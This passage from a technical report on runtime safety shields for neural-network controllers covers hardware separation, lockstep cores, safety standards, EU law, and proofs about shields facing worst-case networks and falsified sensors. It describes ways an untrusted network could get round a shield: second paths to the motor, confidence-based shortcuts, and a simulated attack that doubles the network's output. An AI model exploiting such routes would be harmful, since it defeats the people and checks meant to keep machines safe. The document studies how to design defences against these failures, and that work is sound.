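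Some chips include a separate safety core. Texas Instruments describes one in its Jacinto family that has its own voltage, clock, reset and peripherals, and can keep working while the main processor crashes, hangs or restarts. Circuits called firewalls check accesses on the chip's internal bus, including those that don't come from a processor, and can block the main processor from the safety core's memory. But the safety core and the main processor are still on the same piece of silicon. *A Formally Verified Fail-Operational Safety Concept for Automated Driving* (2020) warns that faults in a chip's shared resources often affect several functions at once.

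A second microcontroller removes that dependence if it has its own voltage regulator and clock. The network then sends its commands over a data link, which takes about 0.16 milliseconds for a 16-byte message at one million bits per second. This doesn't lengthen the cart's reaction delay, because the shield reads the distance sensor itself. But the second chip adds parts that can fail and stop the cart unnecessarily.

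A hard-wired limiter, which has no software, gives the strongest separation. Framatome sells one for the emergency diesel generators of nuclear power stations and gives reaction times of about 3 to 10 milliseconds (Framatome, 2018). It also offers its electronic modules as an alternative to digital control, so that a plant need not rely on software alone (Framatome, 2020). Engineers change what the modules do by rewiring the connections between them.

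Such circuits can apply only simple rules. Suppose a switch 250 millimetres from the end stop cuts the cart's motor power and applies the brake within 10 milliseconds. A cart that passes the switch at 2 m/s hits the stop at 1.75 m/s. The switch also halts every slow, safe approach. A better circuit would brake only if the cart passes the switch faster than 0.96 m/s. This circuit would reproduce one of the 4,096 entries in the shield's table, and each further entry needs another switch.

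In the table below, each arrangement also contains the faults listed in the rows above it.

| Arrangement | Additional faults it contains | What the two sides still share | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function call in one task | Wrong command values | Everything | Almost none |
| Separate task with an MPU | A hung network, stray writes by the processor | Operating system, processor core, memory bus, clock, power | A real-time operating system, a few microseconds per task switch |
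| Virtual machine under a hypervisor | A crash or takeover of the network's operating system | Hypervisor, memory bus, often a cache, clock, power | A larger chip, specialist configuration, slower interrupts |
| Safety core on the same chip | A hang, restart or clock failure of the main processor | Silicon, package, temperature, the board's power supply | A narrower choice of chips, a second program to build |
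| Second microcontroller | Failure of the network's whole chip, including its regulator | The machine's main power supply | A second chip, a data link, more parts that can fail |
| Hard-wired limiter | Software errors in the shield itself | The machine's main power supply | Simple rules only, changes need new wiring |

Both sides may also share a sensor in any of these arrangements, and separating the processors does nothing about a wrong reading.

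### Why only the shield should drive the motor

This separation is useless if the network can command the motor without going through the shield. Suppose the cart's motor drive takes its commands from a data bus that both the shield and the network's software can write to, and executes the latest one. At the start of a period, the shield sends the safe limit of 0.96 m/s. One millisecond later, the network's software sends 3 m/s, and the drive follows that command for the remaining 9 milliseconds. The network then controls the cart 90% of the time, even though the shield has worked correctly in every period and would pass all its tests.

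Developers can easily create a second path by accident, such as a test mode that sends the network's output directly to the drive or a service connector that accepts commands from a laptop. On a single microcontroller, any code that can write to the motor's output registers can take over the motor, so the MPU has to protect those registers as well as the shield's memory. Access to the drive's settings is just as dangerous. If the network's software halves the drive's deceleration, the cart needs about twice the braking distance that the shield calculated.

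To keep the network from bypassing the shield, designers can connect the network only to the shield, and the shield to the drive. Comma.ai uses this layout for openpilot, a driver-assistance system built around a neural network. The documentation page *Safety* requires that openpilot never change the car's path too quickly for the driver to react. A separate interface device called the panda enforces limits on openpilot's commands, and it sends nothing on the car's data buses until someone selects a mode that allows it.

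Extra paths to the motor are harmless if they can only stop the machine. An emergency button, a watchdog and a limit switch can each cut the motor's power, as long as none can restore it while another is still signaling a stop.

### What a hypervisor leaves shared

Hypervisors separate memory well but timing less well. *Shedding Light on Static Partitioning Hypervisors for Arm-based Mixed-Criticality Systems* (Martins and Pinto, 2023) measured four open-source hypervisors on a Zynq UltraScale+, a chip with four Cortex-A53 cores. With a single virtual machine, three of them slowed a set of automotive benchmarks by less than 1%. The fourth, built on the seL4 microkernel, slowed them by up to 7%.

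Martins and Pinto then added a second virtual machine that continuously wrote to memory. The worst-affected program took about 105% longer under the first three hypervisors and up to 125% longer under the fourth. The two virtual machines ran on different cores, so the delay came from the cache and memory they shared. Giving each its own part of the cache cut the worst slowdown to about 58%, but this partitioning slowed programs by up to 20% even without interference from the second virtual machine. Much of the remaining delay came from deeper parts of the memory system, such as the buses and the memory controller.

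Interrupt delays increased more. A timer interrupt reached its program in about 0.2 microseconds without a hypervisor and in 0.84 to 9.4 microseconds with one. When the neighbour was busy, the averages rose to between 7 and 86 microseconds. An 86-microsecond delay fits within the cart's 1-millisecond computing limit, but it would take up more than half of the Bosch motor controller's 150-microsecond period. Only two of the four hypervisors, Xen and Bao, delivered simultaneous interrupts in order of priority. With the other two, a lower-priority interrupt could delay the shield, and the usual calculation would underestimate the shield's response time.

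Limiting how much memory traffic the network's side can create solves most of the problem. *H-MBR* (Oliveira, Costa and colleagues, 2025) adds such a limit to the Bao hypervisor. A hardware counter in each core counts its accesses to the memory bus. If a core uses up its budget before a short, fixed period ends, the hypervisor idles it until the next period starts. Without the limit, interference from another workload made one test program take up to 2.3 times as long. Strict budgets removed the slowdown completely. The limit itself added 14.3% overhead with a 1-microsecond period but under 1% with a 10-microsecond period.

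The network is affected more, because it has to wait whenever it exceeds its budget. This is a good tradeoff because the shield can handle a late command.

### A pendulum and a rover on divided chips

In *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) built two machines around a hypervisor called CLARE. Three of the seven authors have ties to Accelerat, the company that develops CLARE.

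The first machine was a Furuta pendulum, in which a motor turns a horizontal arm and a pole swings freely at the arm's end. The controller has to keep the pole upright. A small neural network with 128 hidden neurons ran under Linux on three cores of a Zynq UltraScale+. The fourth core ran a conventional controller and the safety monitor under Erika3, a real-time operating system. Only software on that core could read the sensors and drive the motor.

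Every 4 milliseconds, the safe side measured the pendulum's state and put it in a mailbox that holds one message. The Linux side ran the network on that state and put the resulting command in a second mailbox. Every 2 milliseconds, the monitor checked whether a fresh command had arrived and whether the pendulum was still in a recoverable state.

For the second check, the monitor calculated *x*′*Px*, where *x* lists the two angles and their rates of change, measured from the upright resting position, and *P* is a 4-by-4 table of weights. The monitor multiplied each pair of entries in *x* together, multiplied the product by the matching weight, and added up the results. The sum is zero when the pole stands still and upright, and grows with the square of the deviation.

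Nesti and colleagues chose *P* so that the conventional controller could recover from every state in which the sum is below 1. The network stays in control until the sum reaches 1. The conventional controller then takes over, and the network resumes only when the sum falls below 0.1. Because the sum grows with the square of the deviation, 0.1 corresponds to about 32% of the deviation at which the switch occurred. This gap keeps the two controllers from alternating rapidly at the boundary. When Nesti and colleagues pushed the pole hard, the network drove it towards instability. The monitor switched to the conventional controller, which steadied the pole, and the network resumed.

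Calculating the sum took 0.17 to 0.38 microseconds in 10,000 samples. The longest observed times for reading the sensors, exchanging messages, calculating the sum and choosing a controller add up to less than 13 microseconds. The round trip to the network and back took 0.29 to 3.98 milliseconds, so the slowest finished only 24 microseconds before the end of the 4-millisecond period. At one sample per period, 10,000 samples cover 40 seconds. A longer run under Linux could easily include a round trip that misses the deadline, which is one reason the monitor checks for fresh commands.

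Nesti and colleagues point out that the published rule tests the current state instead of a predicted next one, so a bad command could move the pendulum into an unrecoverable state before the next check. They left out the prediction because time and resources were limited, the region defined by *P* is smaller than the true recoverable region, and the problem never occurred in their experiments.

The argument about time is weak because, near the upright position, a simple linear model can predict the next state with about 20 multiplications, roughly as many as the monitor already needs for *x*′*Px*. The argument about the region is better. Nesti and colleagues simulated starting states along the region's boundary while varying the model's parameters by 5%, and the conventional controller recovered from all of them. But they didn't calculate how far one bad command can move the pendulum in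 4 milliseconds, so nobody knows whether the extra room is large enough.

The second machine was a four-wheeled rover that drove itself along a corridor about 20 metres long with two turns. A laser scanner measured the distance ahead and diagonally to each side ten times a second, and a neural network set the speed and turn rate. The shield capped the speed at 1.5 m/s when an obstacle was fairly near and at 1 m/s when it was nearer. In the closest zone, the shield stopped the rover until a person confirmed it could continue. When someone threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the shield issued a stop command within one 100-millisecond period.

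To simulate an attack, Nesti and colleagues used the internet connection on the neural network's side of the system to double the network's output, which raised the rover's top speed from 1 to 2 m/s. The rover weaved from side to side and repeatedly entered the outer zones. The shield slowed it there, and the rover reached the end of the course without a safety stop.

This attack tested the speed limits more than the hypervisor. The attacker changed one number that the shield was designed to check, and didn't try to crash Linux, flood the memory bus or seize the motor interface. Nesti and colleagues concede that it may not count as a proper cyberattack. One successful run also can't show that the side zones are still large enough at 2 m/s. They had kept these zones small to avoid needless stops in a corridor 2 metres wide, partly because they assumed the network could never exceed 1 m/s,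 which was no longer true under the attack.

The rover's separation was also weaker than the pendulum's. Its safe side ran Linux too, because Linux had the drivers for the scanner and supported ROS 2, a widely used framework for robot software. Nesti and colleagues removed internet access and unnecessary services from that side, and its work finished within 100 milliseconds in all 3,000 samples. But this Linux could not guarantee that the shield would always finish within a set time, and both sides ran the same version of Ubuntu, so a single error in Ubuntu could affect both.

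Hypervisors also took considerable engineering effort. Each of the rover's sensor and motor connections had to be assigned to one side, which complicated testing, and the safe side needed two cores instead of one. Nesti and colleagues consider separate computers unsuitable for machines with tight limits on size, weight and power. That is reasonable when the safe side has to process a laser scan, but the cart's shield needs only a table lookup and a few comparisons, which a very small microcontroller can handle.

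### Lockstep cores

If a processor starts to miscalculate, a shield that runs on it may approve dangerous commands. Many safety microcontrollers detect such errors with *lockstep* cores. *Functional Safety Analysis and Embedded Safety Mechanisms Implementation* (Gravagnone, 2025) describes the usual form, in which two identical cores, a master and a checker, run the same program on the same inputs. A separate circuit compares their results step by step, and a mismatch triggers an alarm or a reset.

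If a particle of radiation flips a bit in the master while it compares the cart's speed with the limit, the master may output "don't brake" while the checker outputs "brake". The comparison circuit then detects the difference. The checker often runs a few clock cycles behind the master so that a voltage dip hits the two cores at different points in the program and is likely to produce different results. Without the delay, the dip could hit both cores at the same instruction and cause the same error in both.

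Lockstep can't detect faulty code. If a programmer enters 1,960 instead of 960 in the speed table, both cores read 1,960 and agree, and the cart hits the stop. The two computers on Ariane 5 agreed in much the same way. IRSN (2017), the French nuclear safety institute, treats faulty logic as a source of failure distinct from random hardware faults, and calls for design principles that keep the logic as free of faults as possible. For the cart, the exhaustive test serves that purpose by finding errors in the program before delivery. Lockstep detects many of the hardware faults that occur afterwards.

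Lockstep doesn't separate the shield from the network. If both run on the same lockstep pair of cores, a stray write by the network corrupts the shield's data for both cores. The checker core only repeats the main core's work, so the pair is no faster than a single core.

### The three levels of E-Gas

Carmakers faced a similar problem when they replaced the cable between the accelerator pedal and the engine with electronics, because a computer error could then open the throttle. According to *E-gas Monitoring Concept* (2019), Audi, BMW, Porsche, Volkswagen and Daimler found that their monitoring systems were nearly alike and agreed on a common standard. In *Efficient Application of Multi-Core Processors Within the 3-Level Monitoring Concept*, Großmann, Hirz and Fabian (2016) date its introduction to the 1990s. Texas Instruments (2023) considers the design suitable for other machines if it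 fits their timing and environment.

E-Gas has three levels:

| Level | Task in a car | Counterpart on the cart |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Calculates the engine commands | The neural network |
| 2 | Compares Level 1's output with permitted values and reacts to errors | The shield |
| 3 | Checks that the processor itself works, with the help of a separate device | An external device that can cut the motor's power |

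Levels 1 and 2 can share a chip. In one design, Texas Instruments puts Level 1 on a coprocessor, Level 2 on the main processor, and the monitoring device for Level 3 outside the chip.

In Level 3, the external device sends the processor a number as a question, the processor performs a set calculation on it, and the device compares the result with the expected answer. Unlike an ordinary watchdog, this test also detects wrong arithmetic. In the MicroAutoBox III, a computer for testing new vehicle functions, dSPACE runs the test on a separate logic chip with its own power supply and clock. The chip can run up to 15 tests at once, each with up to 16 pairs of questions and answers.

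For the cart, a question could be a distance of 250 mm, a measured speed of 496 mm/s and a proposed command of 2,000 mm/s. The processor runs the shield's own code on these values, without sending the result to the motor, and should reply with 960. Each question tests only one table entry, so testing all 4,096 distances at one question every 10 milliseconds takes 41 seconds. A checksum is a better way to find a damaged entry quickly.

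The external device should not cut the power after a single wrong reply, because electrical noise on the link could then stop the cart. But if the device sends a query every 10 milliseconds and cuts the power after the third wrong reply in a row, a broken processor can control the motor for about 30 milliseconds. At 0.96 m/s the cart travels 29 millimetres in that time, and more if the processor speeds it up. The designer has to allow for this distance.

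A shut-off path can also fail without anyone noticing. If the contacts of the cart's power relay weld together, the cart works normally until the device tries to cut the power. The E-Gas guidelines therefore call for a test of the redundant shut-off paths in every driving cycle, as nvdungx explains in *EGAS Architecture Concept*. A car repair manual reproduced in Operation CHARM's *Electronic Control Unit Monitoring* describes such a test. At start-up, the car checks whether the monitoring module can switch off the power stages, the circuits that supply current to the actuators. If it can't, the control unit resets and runs no functions. The cart can run a similar test before each shift by opening the relay, requesting a slow movement and confirming that the wheels stay still.

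### Can one chip be enough?

Modern safety microcontrollers combine lockstep cores, memory checks and internal watchdogs, and Großmann and colleagues ask whether these chips could replace the three-level design. They could plausibly take over much of Level 3. But a chip that has lost its power or clock can't reliably report the failure, so an external device has to detect it. STMicroelectronics' safety guide for its SPC56EL microcontrollers lists an external watchdog, a power monitor and an error monitor for use at ASIL D, the highest automotive integrity level.

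A separate task, an MPU and an external watchdog are probably enough if the cart can damage only its own buffer. If a person could stand between the cart and the stop, the shield should run on a second microcontroller that has the only connection to the motor drive. Developers can then replace the network's entire computer without changing the chip that holds the tested shield.

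## What do safety standards ask of such a module?

Most safety standards let developers concentrate a safety requirement in one small part of a system. Here, developers can assign the requirement to the shield at a high integrity level and treat the network as untrusted. Skoglund, Warg and colleagues (2025), in *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles*, describe this as a well-known pattern. It is attractive, they explain, because engineers can realistically build a simple monitor to a high integrity level, but not the complex part it monitors. If the monitor cannot intervene for every way the complex part can fail, however, the complex part keeps some of the safety requirements.

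DO-178C, the aviation software standard that replaced DO-178B in 2011, allows monitored software to drop to the software level that matches the *loss* of its function, provided the monitor meets certain conditions. The monitoring software must take the level that matches the worst outcome it guards against. Developers must also show that it detects the faults it is meant to detect, and that no single failure can both cause the danger and disable the monitor.

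How far a shield can lower the safety level required of a network depends on what happens when the network is switched off. If the network trims an engine to save fuel, the engine burns more fuel without it, so the network's level can be low. But when the network is the only part that can land the aircraft, losing it is as bad as a wrong command, and a shield that only switches it off doesn't lower the required level.

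### A worked example under ISO 26262

ISO 26262 is the functional safety standard for road vehicles, so it does not cover the cart. Suppose instead that an electric van backs itself up to loading docks all day. A network proposes the speed, and a shield limits it using the cart's stopping formula and the distance to the nearest object behind the van.

The standard grades each hazard on three scales. A van that reverses too fast can crush a worker against the dock, which may be fatal (severity S3). Workers are behind the van for more than a tenth of its operating time (exposure E4). Fewer than nine in ten of them could get out of the way (controllability C3). These are the top grades, and together they give ASIL D, the highest of the four automotive integrity levels. Lowering any one grade by a step would give ASIL C.

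The safety goal is that the van never reverses too fast to stop within the free distance. Developers may split an ASIL D requirement between two independent parts as D and QM, C and A, or B and B. QM stands for quality management, which means ordinary good practice without the standard's safety requirements. With a B and B split, developers would have to show that a trained network meets ASIL B, whereas with D and QM only the shield has to meet the safety requirement, at ASIL D.

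For the second split to count, the developers need evidence on several points:

- The shield achieves the goal alone, whatever the network proposes. An exhaustive test like the cart's supplies much of this evidence, because it includes the worst possible commands.
- The distance sensor, the brake and the circuit that cuts the motor's power also meet ASIL D. A perfect shield cannot make up for a sensor that nobody has assessed.
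- No common cause and no cascading failure can defeat both parts. The developers must analyse everything the two share, such as power supplies and data links, and remove or control each danger they find.
- The shield stops the van within the *fault-tolerant time interval*, the time between a fault and the harm it would cause if nothing intervened.
- The hardware still meets the ASIL D targets, because the split does not relax them. For dangerous random failures, the usual target is fewer than one in 100 million hours.

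The developers must also test the assembled system to ASIL D, even though one of its parts is only QM.

Skoglund and colleagues studied a case in which a shield cannot catch every fault. Their network estimates the charge left in an electric car's battery. A conventional monitor checks voltage and temperature, and it can block the estimate to prevent thermal runaway, in which a battery heats itself uncontrollably. But a wrong estimate can look plausible if it sticks at a valid value, oscillates, or is off by a constant amount. Skoglund and colleagues made the network partly responsible for detecting such faults, so it needs its own tests, such as runs with deliberately disturbed sensor readings.

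The van has a similar gap. The network could park it across a railway crossing with every command within the shield's speed limit. Stopping on the crossing is a separate hazard with its own integrity level, and the stopping formula does not address it.

### Requirements at the highest levels

IEC 61508 is the general standard for electronic safety systems, and many industries have their own versions of it. Its safety integrity levels run from SIL 1 to SIL 4, the strictest. The version for machinery, IEC 62061, stops at SIL 3, so the SIL 4 entries below are stricter than anything the cart would need.

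In the table, M means "mandatory" for anyone who claims to follow the standard. HR means "highly recommended", and developers who leave the measure out must justify this in writing. R means "recommended".

| | IEC 61508, SIL 4 | ISO 26262, ASIL D | DO-178C, Level A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | Treat all the software as SIL 4 unless the parts are shown to be independent (M) | Treat all the software as ASIL D unless freedom from interference is shown (M); analyse dependent failures when splitting a requirement (M) | Where partitions separate software of different levels, confirm that they hold (M) |
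| Timing | Fixed cycle with a guaranteed maximum time, or a time-triggered design (HR); response-time tests (HR); worst-case execution time analysis (R) | Upper estimate of execution time (M) | Check worst-case execution time when verifying the source code (M) |
| Memory | Static resource allocation (HR); no dynamic objects (HR) | Upper estimate of storage (M); no dynamic objects or variables, or a test whenever the program creates one (HR) | Check stack and memory use (M); no general ban on dynamic allocation |
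| Test coverage | 100% MC/DC (HR) | Measure structural coverage (M); MC/DC and branch coverage as the measures (HR) | Complete MC/DC, decision and statement coverage (M) |

Every requirement listed for DO-178C is mandatory, but the standard is not a law. Aviation authorities accept it as one way to show that software is safe, and an applicant may propose another. A project that follows the MISRA rules already meets or exceeds the table's memory requirements.

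The three standards call for tests derived from the requirements, including tests at the edges of the permitted ranges, followed by coverage measurement to find code that those tests missed. IEC 61508 also highly recommends formal proof at SIL 4. None of the three has a general requirement to test every input.

DO-178C has the provision closest to the cart's exhaustive test. It allows exhaustive input testing to replace another verification activity if a component is simple and isolated and its inputs have known bounds. The applicant must define the complete set of valid inputs, show that nothing else influences the component, and agree the plan with the authority. The cart's test of 17 billion cases fits this description well, but an assessor will probably still ask for the MC/DC results from the run.

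### A standard for runtime assurance

ASTM F3269 directly covers the shield's arrangement. The standards body ASTM wrote the 2017 edition for unmanned aircraft and widened it in 2021 to cover aircraft systems in general. ASTM reviews its standards every five years, so the 2021 edition came due for review in 2026.

F3269 describes an architecture in which trusted parts surround an untrusted "complex function". An input manager checks the incoming data, a safety monitor detects approaching danger, and a switch passes control to one or more recovery functions. The trusted parts need assurance in proportion to the hazard. The standard specifies what developers must show about the architecture, but not how to write or test the code inside each part, so developers would normally combine it with a software standard such as DO-178C.

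A switch fits the F-16's ground collision system better than it fits a shield that clips commands, but the cart's designer could treat the clipped speed as the output of a recovery function. The evidence would be much the same, because the trusted code determines what reaches the motor in both cases.

### Standards written for AI

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), usually called TR 5469, covers AI inside a safety function, AI used to design one, and conventional safety functions that protect equipment under AI control. A shield belongs to the last group. TR 5469 is a technical report, so it describes methods but does not require them.

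Its successor, TS 22440, will contain requirements. According to the German standards body DIN's entry for Part 1, *Artificial intelligence*, the document covers the same three uses and is meant to accompany existing functional safety standards. The British body BSI adds that the document considers how security threats can affect safety and gives specific detail on machine learning. Part 3, which contains examples, was still a committee draft when ISO/IEC closed a comment period on 11 April 2026. For now, a developer can use TS 22440 to anticipate future requirements but should base the safety case on IEC 61508.

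For road vehicles, ISO published ISO/PAS 8800 in December 2024. A PAS (publicly available specification) is provisional, and ISO must renew, replace or withdraw it after three years. Skoglund and colleagues explain that the trained model falls under ISO/PAS 8800, while conventional parts stay under ISO 26262, even if they sit inside what the specification calls an AI system. The van's shield therefore needs no AI-specific process, but the network does if it must meet any safety requirement.

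Aviation's equivalent is not finished. Two standards bodies, SAE International and EUROCAE, are writing it jointly and will publish it as SAE ARP6983 and EUROCAE ED-324. The committee's slides, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), gave June 2026 as the publication target and reported about 1,800 comments from the first SAE ballot. EUROCAE's working group page, *WG-114*, still lists ED-324 as a draft in December 2026, with a new target of 31 December.

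The draft in those slides covers only networks that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before they enter service. It leaves reinforcement learning to a second issue, so it excludes many neural controllers. EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, includes reinforcement learning in the proposed third issue of its concept paper on AI, but that paper is guidance and not a finished standard.

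The draft also applies only up to Level C, on a scale where A is the strictest. The committee chose this limit because the technology is new. When two independent functions together guard against a catastrophic failure, ARP4754, the standard for developing whole aircraft systems, allows one at Level A and the other at a lower level, but normally no lower than C. A network behind a Level A shield could therefore need only Level C, which the draft covers. Without the shield, the network would need Level A, which is outside the draft's scope.

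### EU law

The cart is a machine, so in the EU it currently falls under the Machinery Directive of 2006. The Machinery Regulation, 2023/1230, replaces the directive on 20 January 2027 (EUROGIP, *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, 2026). Under the new regulation, a safety component can consist of software alone, so a company that sells a shield separately must show that the shield itself conforms. A cart manufacturer that writes its own shield assesses it as part of the cart's control system.

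The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* requires an outside body to assess some products, including safety components that use machine learning to perform a safety function and whose behaviour evolves, wholly or partly, by itself. The cart's shield is not in this category, because its lookup table and few comparisons do not evolve. A learned shield might be, although the wording does not obviously cover a network whose weights no longer change.

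The AI Act adds a second set of definitions, under which software that only follows rules written by people is not AI, so the cart's shield falls outside the Act. The network is harder to classify. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed the definition of a safety component in July 2026. The term now covers any component meant to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or whose failure endangers them. AI used solely for performance or convenience does not qualify, unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

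The cart's network moves the cart efficiently and has no safety function. Whether its failure "endangers" anyone depends on whether an assessor takes the shield into account, since only the shield keeps a wrong command from driving the cart into the stop. The definition does not mention protection by other components, so both readings are possible. A manufacturer that relies on the shield to argue that the network's failure endangers no one should document why the shield catches every dangerous command. Even a safety component counts as high-risk under this part of the Act only if the product also needs an outside assessment.

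The Omnibus also moved machinery to join cars and aircraft in the part of the Act that leaves technical requirements to each industry's own law. The European Commission must now write requirements equivalent to the Act's high-risk requirements into the Machinery Regulation.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation |
| 2 December 2027 | The AI Act's high-risk rules for listed uses, which include safety components in water, gas and electricity supply |
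| 2 August 2028 | The AI Act's high-risk rules for AI in other regulated products, such as lifts |
| By 2 August 2028 | The new AI requirements within the Machinery Regulation |

Until the machinery sector has its own AI standards, manufacturers may use those written for the AI Act to show that they conform. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, lists only one of these standards as published, on quality management, and the rest as in development.

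Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, object to this interim period. They imagine a forklift whose AI-based emergency brake fails to recognise a person, gives no warning, and leaves no record that would show why. They argue that standards cannot create protections that the law does not guarantee, and that a narrower definition of "safety component" could exclude such a brake. The definition adopted in July covers it, because the brake's purpose is to prevent injury, so it would be excluded only if a later amendment narrowed the definition. Their objection to the delay is stronger, since the Machinery Regulation will apply for up to 18 months before its AI requirements do. The forklift is also the reverse of a shielded controller, because a learned system performs the safety function and has no conventional backup.

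### Does the network still need its own evidence?

Hobbs and colleagues argue that runtime assurance removes the need to design the main controller, here the neural network, to traditional safety standards, which may not suit it anyway. It therefore offers a near-term route to certifying autonomous controllers. But they also say that runtime assurance should add to confidence in the main controller and not be a substitute for that confidence.

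IEC 61508 gives some support to both positions. It lets developers leave an ordinary control system, such as the network, outside the safety functions. They then cannot claim that it fails dangerously less often than once in 100,000 hours (about 11 years), and they must support whatever rate they do claim. If a shield has to act more than once a year, the standard limits how often it may fail dangerously, which at SIL 3 is once in 10 million hours. A shield that meets this limit under constant demand is good enough however often the network errs, so developers can use one to avoid relying on a claim about the network.

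That argument covers only the danger that the shield prevents, but the shield's interventions can also cause harm. Suppose full braking throws the load off the cart and injures somebody once in 100,000 stops. If the network triggers the brake once an hour on each cart, a fleet of 100 carts injures someone about every 1,000 hours of operation. If it triggers the brake once in 1,000 hours on each cart, the fleet injures someone about every million hours. The shield is identical in both fleets and works correctly every time, so the difference comes entirely from the network.

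The developers therefore don't have to prove that each of the network's commands is safe, which was impossible. They do need evidence about how often the shield intervenes, what an intervention can damage, and which hazards the shield does not cover. For the cart, they could measure the intervention rate by counting interventions over a few thousand hours of normal work, with an agreed maximum. Retraining can change this rate even if the shield stays the same, so developers have to repeat the count for each new set of weights.

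## What can still go wrong when the shield works as designed?

A machine can still crash even if its shield passes every test, because the tests don't check whether the sensor readings, the braking figures and the fallback controller are correct. The shield can also keep the machine safe by stopping it so often that it gets little work done.

### Does the guarantee survive a new network?

The main attraction of a shield is that developers can retrain or replace the network without repeating the safety argument. Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, worked out when this is true. Their proof allows for the worst possible network, one that knows the machine's true state, sees which commands the shield would admit and picks the most harmful. Developers may even swap networks while the machine is running. The guarantee holds under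 three conditions:

- The network has no path to the actuator except through the shield.
- Every command that the shield would admit is safe, which means that the fallback controller could still recover afterwards.
- Developers have certified the fallback controller, so it keeps the machine safe whenever the shield hands over to it.

The cart meets the second condition. At 250 mm from the end stop, its shield allows every speed up to 0.96 m/s, and the exhaustive test covered all of them. Even if an adversarial network output 0.96 m/s every time, the cart would still stop.

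The condition covers the whole admitted set because a new network may propose different commands from the old one. Suppose the shield wrongly admits 1.5 m/s at one distance, but the present network never proposes that speed there. The cart could run for years without an accident until a retrained network proposes it. Wan and colleagues prove that, for the worst network, the probability of executing an unsafe command equals the probability that the admitted set contains one. An unsafe command in this sense doesn't always cause an accident, so a machine that breaks the condition may still avoid one.

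A shortcut in the shield's code can break the guarantee, just as a stray wire can. If the shield skips its check whenever the network reports high confidence, a faulty network that always reports high confidence will never be checked. The network's output must therefore only be able to make the shield stricter.

The shield guarantees only safety. A worse network outputs more commands that the shield has to reject, so the machine slows down or stops more often.

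### How ten tries turn 5% into 40%

Some safety gates test each proposal statistically, for example with a learned estimate of the danger or a few simulated runs. Suppose such a gate admits 5% of unsafe commands. Many planners respond to a rejection by proposing another command, and carry out the first one that passes. If every candidate is unsafe and the gate's errors are independent, the chance that it rejects ten in a row is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, so the chance that an unsafe command gets through is about 40%. With 50 tries, it is about 92%.

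Wan and colleagues point out that the result depends on how the errors are related. Over ten tries, the risk stays at 5% if the gate makes the same mistake about every candidate, but rises to 50% if no two errors coincide. A designer therefore can't judge how safe the machine is from the 5% figure alone, even if the planner is not adversarial.

A similar problem arises over time even if the controller proposes only one command per period. The cart's shield runs 360,000 times an hour. If each check had a one-in-a-million chance of admitting an unsafe command, and the errors were independent, the chance of admitting at least one unsafe command in an hour would be about 30%. Staying within the SIL 3 limit of one dangerous failure in 10 million hours would require a chance per check below about 3 in 10 trillion. Testing a sample of commands could not establish a rate that low.

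### Where the remaining risk lies

A deterministic check avoids this problem. For a given distance, the cart's table returns the same limit however often the network asks. Under the three conditions, Wan and colleagues then get a simple upper limit on the probability of an accident over a whole period of operation:

*P*(accident) ≤ Γ + *η*

Γ is the probability that the machine's true state ever falls outside the range the shield allows for, and *η* is the probability that the safety argument made at design time fails. For the cart, Γ covers a sensor that overestimates the distance by more than the designer's margin, and *η* covers brakes that deliver less than 2 m/s². A check with random errors would add a third term for every period.

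The shield should allow only commands that are safe in every state consistent with the measurements. If the sensor reads 250 mm and can be wrong by up to 5 mm, the shield uses 245 mm and allows about 0.95 m/s. If the error can be up to 50 mm, the shield uses 200 mm and allows about 0.86 m/s. A less accurate sensor therefore slows the cart but does not make it less safe, as long as the designer knows the true error limit.

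Setting a limit on sensor error takes care, because data sheets often describe single readings and the designer needs a limit that holds throughout the run. A sensor that is accurate to 5 mm in 99.9% of readings exceeds that error about once every ten seconds at 100 readings a second. Setting a separate limit for each quantity can also overstate how often all the limits hold at once. In an example from Wan and colleagues, 13 independent measurements are each within their stated range 95% of the time, but all 13 are within range together only 51% of the time.

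### When two situations look the same

No check can make up for a sensor that cannot detect the danger. Suppose a glass door sometimes closes across the cart's rail, and the cart's laser scanner sees straight through it. Full speed is safe when the door is open and dangerous when it is closed. Wan and colleagues prove that any shield, however clever, must satisfy

*α* + *β* + *δ* ≥ 1

Here *α* is the probability that the shield allows full speed when the door is closed, and *β* is the probability that it refuses full speed when the door is open. *δ* measures how well the readings distinguish the two situations. It is 0 if the readings have the same distribution in both and 1 if the two distributions don't overlap.

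The shield admits full speed with probability 1 − *β* when the door is open. Closing the door changes the probability of any decision based on the readings by at most *δ*, so *α*, the probability that the shield still admits full speed, is at least 1 − *β* − *δ*. Rearranging this inequality proves the formula.

If the scanner cannot detect the glass at all, *δ* is 0. A shield that makes the dangerous mistake at most 1% of the time must refuse full speed at least 99% of the time when the door is open. If *δ* is 0.6, the shield must still refuse at least 39% of the time. Taking more readings helps only if the glass affects them.

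The designer can still make the cart safe. An interlock can hold the door open while the cart moves, which removes the dangerous case. The shield can limit the cart to a speed that is safe whether the door is open or closed, or stop it if no such speed exists. A switch on the door frame is often the best solution, because it lets the shield detect whether the door is open.

### When someone falsifies the measurements

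An attacker can deliberately make two situations look the same. In *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack*, Al-Eryani (2026) studied this in mobile phone networks, where a learned controller shifts load between radio cells and a monitor switches to a fallback when a cell nears overload. Some of the monitor's data comes from phones, which may belong to an attacker.

Al-Eryani assumes noise-free measurements and a monitor that intervenes only when the load has actually left its normal range. Such a monitor can withstand *q* falsified measurements only if the measurements left after removing any 2*q* of them are still enough to determine whether the system is safe. If the attacker can steer the system into the hidden states, this condition is both necessary and sufficient.

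The cart example shows why the number doubles. If one of two distance sensors reads 250 mm, the other reads 500 mm, and an attacker controls one of them, either reading could be false. A third sensor that reads 250 mm shows that the 500 mm reading is false, so protection against one false sensor requires three sensors. Protection against two requires five, because with four the attacker can produce a tie.

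With only two sensors, using the smaller reading keeps the cart safe, but the attacker can stop it at any time by reporting a distance of zero. Al-Eryani proves that if the measurements don't meet the condition, the monitor must either miss some dangerous states or interrupt some safe ones.

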